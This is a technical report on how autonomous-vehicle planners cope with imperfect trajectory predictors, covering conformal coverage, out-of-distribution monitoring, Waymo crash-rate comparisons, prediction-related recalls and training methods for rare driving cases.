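In the earlier example of a manufacturer's safety calculation, one driver in 1,000 pulled out late and the predictor could miss at most 0.5% of those drivers. Guaranteeing this through overall coverage would require δ = 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005. The engineer would then need at least 199,999 recorded cases, because with fewer, k exceeds n and the circle becomes infinite. With exactly 199,999 cases, the radius is the largest recorded error, and the ego vehicle could hardly move in traffic.

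### Coverage for particular groups, and under distribution shift

The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for different situations. Shu and colleagues did this for GameFormer on nuPlan, using rectangular regions instead of circles. The table gives the regions' average area in square metres.

| Situation | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 28.8 | 96.4 | 529.2 |
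| Lane changes | 68.5 | 233.5 | 657.1 |
| Intersections | 303.5 | 691.1 | 1,312.5 |

At intersections, the 95% regions achieved 95.8% coverage, but their area was 1,312.5 square metres, equivalent to a square with sides of about 36 metres. Using a separate risk measure, Shu and colleagues consider the forecasts there reliable for only about the first second, even at the 80% target. The planner, however, needs a forecast of at least 2.3 seconds at the critical time.

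Separate calibration helps only if the planner knows which group a case belongs to. The planner can see that a car is waiting at a junction, but it can't group drivers who will pull out late because it can't identify them in advance. In an earlier invented example, 3% of stationary cars pulled out after the critical time, so a region with 95% coverage for all stationary cars can exclude all of these late departures.

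A cleverer method can't guarantee coverage for every kind of case either. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injuries in car crashes, cites proofs that exact coverage for every possible input requires regions too large to be useful. Its method therefore guarantees coverage only for a limited number of predefined groups. In its audits of groups defined by driver safety, the smallest calibration group had 2,787 records. The roundabout data in the 2023 benchmark had 33 critically accepted gaps, and with 33 cases, the highest coverage a finite region can guarantee is 33/34, or 97%.

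Two recent medical studies show problems with calibrating for small or difficult groups. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which uses data on Alzheimer's disease, calibrating each group separately gave too little coverage in 71% of high-risk subgroups, compared with 44% when all patients shared one calibration. For one rare group, the interval shrank to a fifth of the shared width and missed the group's true values. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite problem, that protecting the most difficult group enlarges the regions for everyone. They report that their method reduces differences in coverage between groups without enlarging the regions, but they did not test it on traffic.

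Distribution shift also breaks the guarantee, because the new cases no longer come from the same traffic as the recorded ones. When Long and colleagues calibrated on vehicles going straight and tested on turning vehicles, coverage fell from the intended 90% to 66.9%. But moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the size of the errors.

Allowing for a limited shift in advance restored the coverage. The simplest version adds 8 metres to the radius, which gave 91.8% coverage with a radius of 31 metres instead of 20. Other versions needed 30 to 37 metres. No method could do much better with this predictor, because a tenth of its errors on turning vehicles were larger than 29.7 metres. The engineer must choose the allowance before knowing how large the shift will be, and the guarantee fails if the allowance is too small.

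### Detecting a bad forecast and switching

A planner can look for signs that a particular forecast is wrong and then switch to another predictor, instead of enlarging every region. Sun, Jia and Dragan tested this with two predictors in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021). One was a recurrent neural network. The other assumed that drivers pursue goals, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and calculated the path that best served those goals. The network was more accurate on familiar traffic, with average errors of 0.36 to 0.53 metres, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 metres for the goal-based predictor.

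They then created unfamiliar conditions by testing on roundabout exits or maps missing from the training data, or by adding noise to the observed motion. They compared four ways of deciding when to switch:

- An ensemble of five networks, which signals a problem when the networks' forecasts disagree.
- A generative model, which tries to recognise motion unlike the training data.
- A classifier trained to recognise bad forecasts, using the network's largest errors on its own training data as examples.
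- An online check, which compares the forecast with what the driver actually does over the next 5 or 30 time steps.

The table shows the average errors in the unfamiliar conditions, in metres.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Goal-based predictor alone | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switching by ensemble | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
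| Switching by generative model | 0.91 | Not reported | 1.46 |
| Switching by classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switching by online check, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Switching by online check, 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The ensemble was unreliable because its networks often made the same wrong forecast. Sun, Jia and Dragan suspect that training leads the networks to similar solutions even from different starting points. The simple classifier did surprisingly well because it had learned to recognise typical faults, such as a predicted path that leaves the road or runs a stop sign, and these faults looked the same in unfamiliar places.

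The 30-step check has the lowest errors, but the forecasts are only 30 steps long, so each one has ended by the time the check gives a result. Sun, Jia and Dragan recommend using the online check as a last line of defence, alongside a faster method.

The classifier would probably not help at the junction, because a forecast in which the waiting car stays put looks normal. Sun, Jia and Dragan acknowledge that the classifier could miss forecasts that are plausible but wrong. Switching to a predictor that assumes drivers avoid collisions wouldn't help much either, because it would also expect the driver to wait. When another driver behaves strangely, slowing down is a better fallback than switching to a second predictor.

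Newer monitors track the predictor's errors over time. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors alternate between a low and a high level, often with no visible change in the number of vehicles, their speeds or the map. The high level accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the dataset and predictor. A monitor with one fixed threshold would therefore raise many false alarms in ordinary city traffic.

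*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a monitor that allows for this switching. It compares pairs of consecutive prediction errors with the pairs usual in the training data, adds up the differences and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The monitor distinguished altered from normal driving with an AUC of 0.93 on motorways and 0.84 in dense city traffic. But with the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered cases, it raised false alarms in 24% of normal cases on motorways and 39% in dense traffic. A vehicle that slowed down at every alarm would often do so needlessly.

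The average delay before an alarm was about 17 time steps, or 1.7 seconds at ten observations a second and over 8 seconds at two. This figure may be unreliable because it is shorter than the blocks of 50 errors that the method compares. Guo and Su also created the altered cases artificially, by moving recorded positions half a metre on average.

A more basic limit is that the monitor can measure an error only after the road user has moved. If snow has made the last minute of forecasts worse, the monitor may detect the errors and signal the planner to slow down before the next junction, but it can't give advance warning of a driver who behaves normally until pulling out.

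### When caution causes the crash

Braking in response to an uncertain prediction can be dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. Suppose a car follows the ego vehicle at 50 km/h with a gap of 14 metres, or about one second. Its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 3 m/s², the follower stops in time, but at 6 m/s² the follower hits it at about 25 km/h. Under RSS the follower would be to blame for not keeping 34 metres away, but people in both cars could be hurt.

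This risk also limits how low the braking threshold should be. Suppose one needless hard stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, and such a collision is a tenth as bad as hitting the turning car. A needless stop then does, on average, 1/100,000 as much harm as hitting the car. If the probability of hitting the car is below 1/100,000, braking hard does more harm than good, even if lost time counts for nothing. These figures are invented, but some such limit always exists. The limit is much lower for gentle braking, which is a good reason to slow down early.

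Caution can also stop traffic. Mertens and colleagues used recordings that showed only 35 metres of the main road on each side of a junction, so approaching cars came into view about 2.5 seconds before they arrived. They point out that a simulated driver on the side road who always allowed for a car just out of view would never find a large enough gap. To avoid this, they extended the recorded tracks 6 seconds into the past. Where drivers can see each other, a planner that slows for every waiting car will probably lead more of their drivers to turn.

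### The same late driver under each method

Suppose the waiting driver gives no sign of moving until 3.1 seconds and then pulls out, accelerating at 4 m/s². An ego vehicle still travelling at 50 km/h is 17 metres away at that moment. After a delay of half a second it has 10 metres left, which is too little to stop in, and the two cars collide.

| Method | Time lost if the driver waits | Result if the driver pulls out late |
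|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets, physical limits only | About 6 s, plus standing time | No crash, because the ego vehicle is already stopping |
| RSS, or reachable sets with traffic rules | None | Crash |
| Contingency planning, turn in the forecast | 0.4 s if the forecast soon drops the turn, about 6 s or more if not | No crash if the turn stays in the forecast |
| Contingency planning, turn missing | None | Crash |
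| Conformal region that leaves out the lane | None | Crash |
| Monitoring, no alarm | None | Crash |

A vehicle can avoid this crash only if it has already slowed down. Some of the uncertainty can't be removed by the critical time, so no method can avoid the delay of slowing down and also protect against a driver who looks just like all the others. In less extreme cases, where the other car starts earlier or accelerates more gently, emergency braking may still be enough.

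All of these methods make an imperfect predictor easier to accept if a fixed rule keeps the vehicle safe and the forecast only saves time. Reachable sets can determine the maximum speed at each distance, and contingency planning can then choose the most efficient way to wait for more information. A conformal region can help determine how early to slow for a car that is already moving. A monitor can make the planner stop using the forecasts for a while, for example in snow.

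If the planner holds 50 km/h past the 32-metre mark because of the forecast, the forecast has to be much better. Contingency planning can tolerate poor probabilities here, but the forecast must include the turn as a possibility. Conformal prediction would need a separate guarantee for drivers who turn late, and the planner can't identify them in time. A planner that always keeps a fallback for everything the driver could physically do doesn't rely on the forecast in this way, but with braking limited to 3 m/s², it has to stop at this junction.

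## What the record of driverless vehicles on public roads shows

No planning method fully solves the problem of the late driver, but driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic every day. Waymo had more than 4,000 of them in 15 American cities by September, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). If their predictors failed on most dangerous cases, we would expect many crashes, but Waymo's cars have had few.

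### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo reports on its *Safety Impact* page that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes on ordinary streets in five urban areas, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers covering the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
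|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on charts, so the intervals in the table are calculated from its published counts using the exact Poisson method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a count. They don't include any uncertainty in the human benchmark. The last row has the widest interval because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark.

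The Waymo counts come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Because about 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, Waymo corrects the human injury rate upwards. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate human crash rates slightly.

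Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and the human drivers it is compared with. Comparing its figures with the 1.9 instead would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

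*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the first 56.7 million miles and was published in a peer-reviewed journal. The reviewers saw the method and the earlier data, but not the 2026 figures.

The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars, which is a fair objection to it. Waymo partly answers this objection with an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's injury claims over 25 million miles were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of people driving recent-model cars. No comparable crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

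Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval of about 60% to 76% by the same Poisson calculation. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

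The results for single cities vary much more. In San Francisco, IIHS found a crash rate only 35% below that of human drivers, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% above. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period, which may explain some of the difference. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may explain more, as it affects the benchmark directly. So the overall finding looks solid, but the percentage for any one city depends a good deal on how the comparison is made.

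### The types of crash

If poor prediction often caused crashes, the damage should show up where vehicles' paths cross.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Vehicle and cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

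The first row, which should include most turns across an oncoming car, shows one of the largest reductions. This is the best evidence in the record that Waymo's cars cope with drivers like the one at the junction.

The crashes in the last row make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table doesn't show which vehicle hit which. Some of these crashes may come from needless braking, but a robotaxi waiting at a red light can also be hit from behind, so the small reduction is only weak evidence of needless braking.

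### Crashes that companies attributed to prediction

A company that finds a safety defect files a recall report with NHTSA. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often finished before it files the report. Five of these reports list wrong predictions as a cause, and three of the five are from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

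In two of the five cases, the automated vehicle predicted that another car would enter its path, but the car did not. The first case is much like the junction example with the roles reversed, because the automated vehicle was turning left. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise vehicle predicted that this car would turn right into the same street, and braked hard mid-turn. The oncoming car went straight and hit the Cruise vehicle's right rear side.

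Cruise disabled such left turns across its fleet, shrank its service area, and installed software with better prediction a month later, in July 2022. It described the crash as the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. Even so, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 26,000. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver. NHTSA, however, said that the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" (Euronews, 2022).

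The second case involved a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, in Las Vegas in April 2025. A car crept out of a driveway towards the Zoox vehicle's lane. The Zoox vehicle slowed and steered right to pass it, but the car stopped to give way and the two collided, according to Claims Journal (2025). Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, kept its driverless vehicles off faster routes for a few days, and then updated the software on all 270 vehicles.

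It makes sense that the fault is limited to higher speeds. At 40 mph, a vehicle braking at 3 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop, so it must commit to a plan three seconds before arrival. At that point there is less evidence of what the driver of a creeping car will do than there would be at a lower speed, when the vehicle can commit later.

Both were false alarms, which the earlier comparison treated as needless stops. A false alarm can do more harm than a needless stop if the planner swerves, or stops where other traffic has to pass. A test that counts only missed drivers would have overlooked both faults. The safety test for a planner that steers around predicted paths should also include drivers who creep forward and then wait.

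Two other recalls involve vehicles in two parts. In March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise vehicle. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software assumed the hidden front was still moving and would take the rear with it, but the bus was slowing. The Cruise vehicle braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Cruise updated the software on all 300 vehicles within two days. A software release in January had introduced the fault, so the company's driving before then could not have revealed it.

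In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane, and hit it at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. No one was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states only that the software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. Waymo (2024) traced this to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Presumably the software predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck or drive off in the direction it was facing. Waymo updated all 444 vehicles by mid-January 2024.

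The second collision is a real example of the clustering of failures described earlier, since both vehicles ran the same software.

The evidence is weakest in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covers 1,194 vehicles that sometimes braked unexpectedly when a car or cyclist came up fast from behind. Wrongly predicting the path of that car or cyclist was one of three possible causes, along with degraded sensor data and false alarms about something ahead. Cruise linked as many as eight collisions to the problem and fixed it with changes to perception, prediction and planning. It filed the recall to close an NHTSA investigation, although it disagreed with the agency's conclusion.

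Later recalls appear to have other causes. For example, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes unnecessary lane crossings to mislabelled parked vehicles, route changes and badly executed manoeuvres. One open case could involve prediction. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, but its opening summary doesn't attribute the collision to a wrong prediction.

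Five recalls in about three years can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because a wrong forecast leads to a recall only if it causes harm or somebody notices the pattern. The many that emergency braking or luck made harmless are missing. The companies also write the reports themselves and use "prediction" loosely. The bus crash, for example, began with a wrong estimate about something the sensors could no longer detect, which another engineer might have called a perception fault.

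### What a fleet's crash record can prove

A low crash rate is a result of the whole vehicle. Suppose, as a simplification, that the ego vehicle crashes with a driver who pulls out late only if the predictor misses that driver and everything else fails too:

crashes per late turn = share of late turns the predictor misses × share of those misses that end in a crash

The fleet record measures only the product of the predictor's miss rate and the chance that a miss leads to an injury. As an invented example, suppose Waymo's cars pass one waiting driver per mile, and one in 1,000 of those drivers pulls out after the critical time. The cars would then have met about 271,000 late turns. If all 15 injury crashes at intersections came from these, one late turn in 18,000 ended in an injury. A predictor that misses one late driver in 200 would fit that record if one miss in 90 led to an injury. A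 predictor that misses half of them would also fit if one miss in 9,000 led to an injury. The first could meet the manufacturer's limit from the earlier safety calculation, but the second would exceed it by a factor of 100.

Several things besides the predictor keep the product low. The sensors cover all directions, and the safety layers described earlier may stop the vehicle even when the forecast is wrong. Waymo also chooses where to drive. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. Its cars can ask a remote human agent for help in confusing situations. The agent could hardly respond in the two seconds before a collision, but may well keep a vehicle from getting into a difficult scene.

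Crash records need the most caution as evidence on the 2023 claim by Schumann and colleagues, which was about timid driving. A vehicle that slows for every waiting car would support that claim even if its crash record were excellent. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not measure needless braking or lost time, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

The record also pools many versions of the software. Waymo reports 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The later 200 million miles had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The newer software is probably better, though the mix of cities also changed. An average over past versions doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as safe, as the fault in Cruise's January release showed.

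Deaths are still too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is near the national death rate. Waymo has driven slightly less than that, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was struck by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). With one fatal crash, the distance needed rises to about 475 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths.

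There is little record to judge other companies by, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which discloses its mileage voluntarily. Cruise, which accounts for three of the five recalls, had 50 crashes in the IIHS data that were serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside the company can say how many driverless miles its cars had driven.

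Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars handled edge cases badly, because at its scale pedestrians regularly step out from behind parked cars and other drivers regularly run red lights. This argument is convincing for hazards that come up every week. The record also shows that a planner can use an imperfect predictor safely if the system has enough other safeguards, so someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo car in Phoenix doesn't need to know the predictor's calibration error.

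The argument is much weaker for hazards that the fleet has met only a few times, such as a pickup travelling backwards at an angle. It is also of little use to an engineer who wants to put a similar predictor into a different vehicle, drive faster past waiting cars, or remove a backup. That engineer needs the first factor in the formula on its own. Outsiders can't measure it, because they can't run the companies' predictors on the tests used for public models.

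The companies could measure this from their own logs. If the invented rates are anywhere near right, Waymo's logs contain hundreds of times as many late turns as the 600 that the manufacturer in the earlier example needed. Waymo could count how often the forecast chance of a turn was below the planner's braking threshold at the critical time, and let an independent body check the count. The crash reports that companies now have to file don't include that figure.

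## How predictors could be made reliable on edge cases

Waymo could use its driving logs to train better predictors as well as to test them. But more data may improve a model's predictions on average without similarly improving its predictions of rare behaviour, such as a driver pulling out late. In that case, engineers would need training methods aimed at rare cases, or models that include some knowledge of how drivers decide.

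### More data and larger models

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning A Technical Report*, measured how Waymo's motion-forecasting models improve with scale. Using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, they trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. Each model receives five seconds of past motion and forecasts the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. It builds a path from small steps, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. The training loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the real next step.

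For the best model at each level of computing power C, the loss on new data followed a power law with a floor:

loss = a × C^b + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. If b were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining loss above L∞.

The study also shows how to divide extra computing between a larger model and more data:

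best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the training compute, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same compute, and needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because uncommon driving behaviour takes many examples to learn. Small models are convenient in a vehicle, where a delay of even a tenth of a second matters.

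Position errors also fell with scale, as did failures in closed-loop simulation after brief extra training had turned the predictors into planners. The simulated scenes were chosen to be interesting and varied, which makes the simulation result the study's most relevant one for edge cases. But "failures" included both collisions and getting much further or much less far than the human driver did, so a falling total doesn't show that collisions fell at the same rate.

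### Do rare cases improve as fast as the average?

Baniodeh and colleagues break their results down by type of road user, but not by how rare the behaviour is. Even between types, the gains were uneven, and extra computing improved forecasts faster for Waymo's own vehicle than for other vehicles.

Rare cases barely affect an average, as shown earlier, so the overall loss could keep falling even if the models did not improve on those cases.

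A rough calculation shows how far rare cases might lag. The study splits the loss into a floor, a part due to limited model size N and a part due to limited data D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Suppose one kind of encounter makes up a thousandth of the data, and a model learns about it only from examples of that kind. D in the last term then shrinks to D/1,000, and the model needs a thousand times as much data to predict these encounters as well as it now predicts ordinary traffic. With the exponent of 0.44, a thousand times the data corresponds to nearly seven million times the computing.

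This is probably too pessimistic, because models transfer some of what they learn. When Baniodeh and colleagues left Waymo's own vehicle out of the training targets, the models still predicted it reasonably well from what they had learned about other road users. A late turn also shares most of its motion with an early one. The published curves don't show how much this helps at the junction. Waymo could find out with little extra work by scoring the same 84 models on a fixed set of rare situations and fitting a separate curve.

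Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor comes mostly from limited data, overlapping training examples and a basic set of inputs, though it may represent uncertainty that no model could remove. If the inputs are the cause, adding a camera view of the driver's head could lower the floor where more of the same tracks could not.

Researchers outside the large companies run short of data even with small models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, trained models of 0.8 to 11.6 million parameters on Waymo's public dataset. Even after they enlarged the data eightfold with altered copies, the largest model did slightly worse on new scenes than one less than half its size. Academic researchers can't simply repeat the Waymo experiment, so they have more reason to look for methods that make better use of rare examples.

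### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest method is to count rare cases more heavily in training, or to show them to the model more often. In the earlier example of six predicted paths, using the sixth path for driving straight on reduced the average error by 0.30 metres, while using it for a turn reduced the error by only 0.20. If each turning driver counts twice, the reduction from the turning path rises to 0.40 metres, and training favours that path.

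The cost is that the probabilities change. If training counts drivers who go w times as heavily as drivers who wait, a model that learns perfectly will output

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If the true probability p is 0.1% and the weight is 100, the model outputs about 9%, and the planner brakes for almost everyone. An engineer who knows the weight can reverse the formula to recover p. The engineer can also give extra weight to every example of a situation, such as a car waiting while another approaches fast, whether the driver then goes or waits. Drivers who go and drivers who wait then keep their natural proportions, so the probabilities need no correction.

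Neither version adds information. Thirty-three late drivers counted a hundred times each are still 33 drivers, and a large network can memorise them. Rao and colleagues warn of this overfitting when they review such methods. Their own model, SAML, tries to get more out of each rare example through meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can adapt quickly from a few cases. It works in four steps:

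1. SAML calculates a "tail index", a measure of how unusual the situation is, from the road user's past motion and the risk from its neighbours.
2. It compares the situation with a memory of prototypes, each representing one type of motion.
3. If none of the prototypes matches closely, it shifts weight towards the rare types. Without this step, the model would tend to treat anything unfamiliar as ordinary driving.
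4. It adjusts the prototypes slightly to fit the new examples, and uses the result to produce its paths. During training, an outer loop tunes the rest of the network so that these small adjustments work well.

The third step appears to matter most, since removing it raised the end-point error on the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases by 30.5%. Even with it, the best of five predicted paths ended 14.7 metres from the true position on those cases, against 18.5 metres for the next-best model. Each model was scored on the cases where its own errors were largest. This avoids favouring one model, but the models were therefore compared on different cases.

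At the junction, the tail index has little information to use, because a stationary car has no changes of speed and no curve in its path. One of the risk measures is closing speed divided by distance. When the ego vehicle is 60 metres away, this is 13.9/60, or about 0.23 per second, whether or not the driver is about to turn. SAML may flag the situation as risky, but the index can't identify the late driver.

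Rao and colleagues describe two cases in which SAML predicted the wrong direction of travel. In one, a car unexpectedly reversed along a two-way road, but SAML predicted that it would drive forward. In the other, a car stood at an angle as if about to back into a parking space. SAML predicted that it would reverse, but it moved forward a little. In this second case, SAML detected that something was unusual but still got the driver's intention wrong.

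### Learning to combine familiar situations

LongComp includes a training method as well as the test on held-out combinations described earlier. Stoler and colleagues added two components to MTR, a transformer-based predictor.

The first has three layers of twelve small network modules. A gating network sets how much each module contributes, based on the road user's own context and its social context. If some modules have specialised in cars waiting to turn and others in vehicles approaching fast, the gating network can combine them for a case that has both, even though the two never appeared together in the training data.

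The second is an extra output that estimates how wrong a Kalman filter's forecast will be after two, four and six seconds. For a stationary car, this amounts to estimating how far the car will move, which is close to the information the planner needs.

On new combinations of familiar contexts, the two components together cut the extra error from 5.0% to 2.8%. Where at least one context was new, they cut it only from 14.7% to 11.5%, and the end-point error fell from 5.15 to 5.01 metres. The method seems to help when the training data included every context in a situation, and much less when it did not. It added fewer than 100,000 parameters to a model of about 2.5 million, so trying it takes few extra resources. But these results measure displacement error and don't show whether the model became better at predicting who goes first.

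### Generated near-crashes and rewards for safety

If real near-crashes are too rare, engineers can generate artificial ones. Rao and colleagues list several kinds of generator and caution that the generated data may contain artefacts and needs checking against reality. A generator trained on ordinary recordings also can't be used to estimate how often drivers pull out late. It is therefore safer to use generated turns to make the forecast include a turning path, and real traffic to set that path's probability.

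In a related approach, Wang and colleagues collected the scenes in which their model's simulated road users collided, and trained the model further on the human behaviour recorded in those scenes. They compared this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for simulated futures without collisions. They tested three versions, including A2C, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO, which compares several simulated futures with one another and limits how far the model may move from human behaviour.

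| Extra training | Collision rate | Average displacement error | Error of the best simulated future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 2.82 m | 1.32 m |
| Imitation of humans in crash scenes | 0.123 | 2.84 m | 1.33 m |
| Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 0.093 | 2.59 m | 1.46 m |
| Reinforcement learning, A2C | 0.075 | 2.77 m | 2.01 m |

Imitation learning made little difference, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shortage of safety-critical data and the limits of imitation. Reinforcement learning reduced collisions considerably.

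Rewarding a predictor of other drivers for avoiding collisions could be harmful. In the last column, the best simulated future moved further from the truth, especially with A2C, because the futures had become less varied. The predictor learns that drivers avoid collisions, so it may miss the driver who pulls out late in front of the ego vehicle. Wang and colleagues found that discarding simulated futures that end in a collision made the simulated traffic more realistic overall, but the discarded futures include the ones the planner most needs to prepare for.

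### Models that reason in words

Some driving models build on language models, which have learned from text and images about much more than driving. These driving models can describe a scene in words before choosing a path. In principle, such a model could recognise that a pickup facing backwards is being towed, and predict that it will follow the tow truck. That would have helped in the Phoenix collisions, which involved an odd situation that most people understand at a glance.

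The late driver at the junction, by contrast, is in an ordinary situation, and knowing more about the world doesn't reveal what that driver is about to do. A written explanation such as "the car is waiting because it has to give way" might even make a wrong forecast look more convincing. Reasoning also takes computing time, which leaves the planner less time to respond.

The FluidTest results described earlier are a reason for caution, since Poutine, the planner built on a vision-language model, added collision threats more often than the other two planners. However, a result from one model is weak evidence about the whole approach. Stoler and colleagues doubt that large-scale pre-training is enough for driving, because so much driving behaviour is rare. A fair test would give the same model the same junction encounters with and without the written reasoning, and compare the probabilities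 it assigns to a turn.

### Training in closed loop

During training, a model that learns only from recordings starts each prediction from a position that a human driver reached. When its own output steers the vehicle, small errors take it to positions that were not in the recordings, and it has to predict from there. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained models to recover from these errors. The model predicts a six-second path for the ego vehicle, follows it for two seconds, and predicts again from its new position. Training compares each new prediction with the path the human driver took, so the model learns to steer back to that path.

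Training adjusts each predicted path using only the positions that path led to. Otherwise, it would penalise one path for errors that another caused. When Yadav and colleagues dropped this rule, the end-point error at the highest replanning rate was 59% larger.

They also stopped the training signal from flowing back through the steps already driven. Otherwise, the model can reduce its loss by changing an earlier prediction to make the next one easier, instead of learning to correct the error. Models trained with the signal flowing back had their fewest collisions at the replanning rate used in training and did worse at other rates.

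The table gives the share of simulated drives with a collision.

| Dataset | Usual training, one plan for 6 s | Usual training, new plan every 0.5 s | Closed-loop training, one plan for 6 s | Closed-loop training, new plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.97% | 3.95% | 2.96% | 3.08% |
| DeepScenario | 2.23% | 4.46% | 1.90% | 2.92% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.64% | 2.84% | 1.69% | 2.35% |

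At the highest replanning rate, closed-loop training reduced collisions on the three datasets by 22%, 35% and 17%. These gains are useful, but they offset only part of the increase in collisions that frequent replanning caused in conventionally trained models. On all three datasets, models trained in closed loop still collided more often when they replanned every half second than when they followed their first plan to the end. On nuScenes, the two kinds of training gave the same collision rate for the first 1.5 seconds and differed only after that.

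The other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements. Yadav and colleagues tried to make them react during training, but each one was steered towards its recorded destination and so mostly repeated its recorded path. Yadav and Meisen (2026) are more optimistic about a similar method in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*. They report up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes and 79.5% fewer at DeepScenario's crowded intersections, and they recommend a mixture of reacting and replayed traffic. But they replayed all the surrounding traffic in their tests, so it is still unclear how much the reacting traffic contributes.

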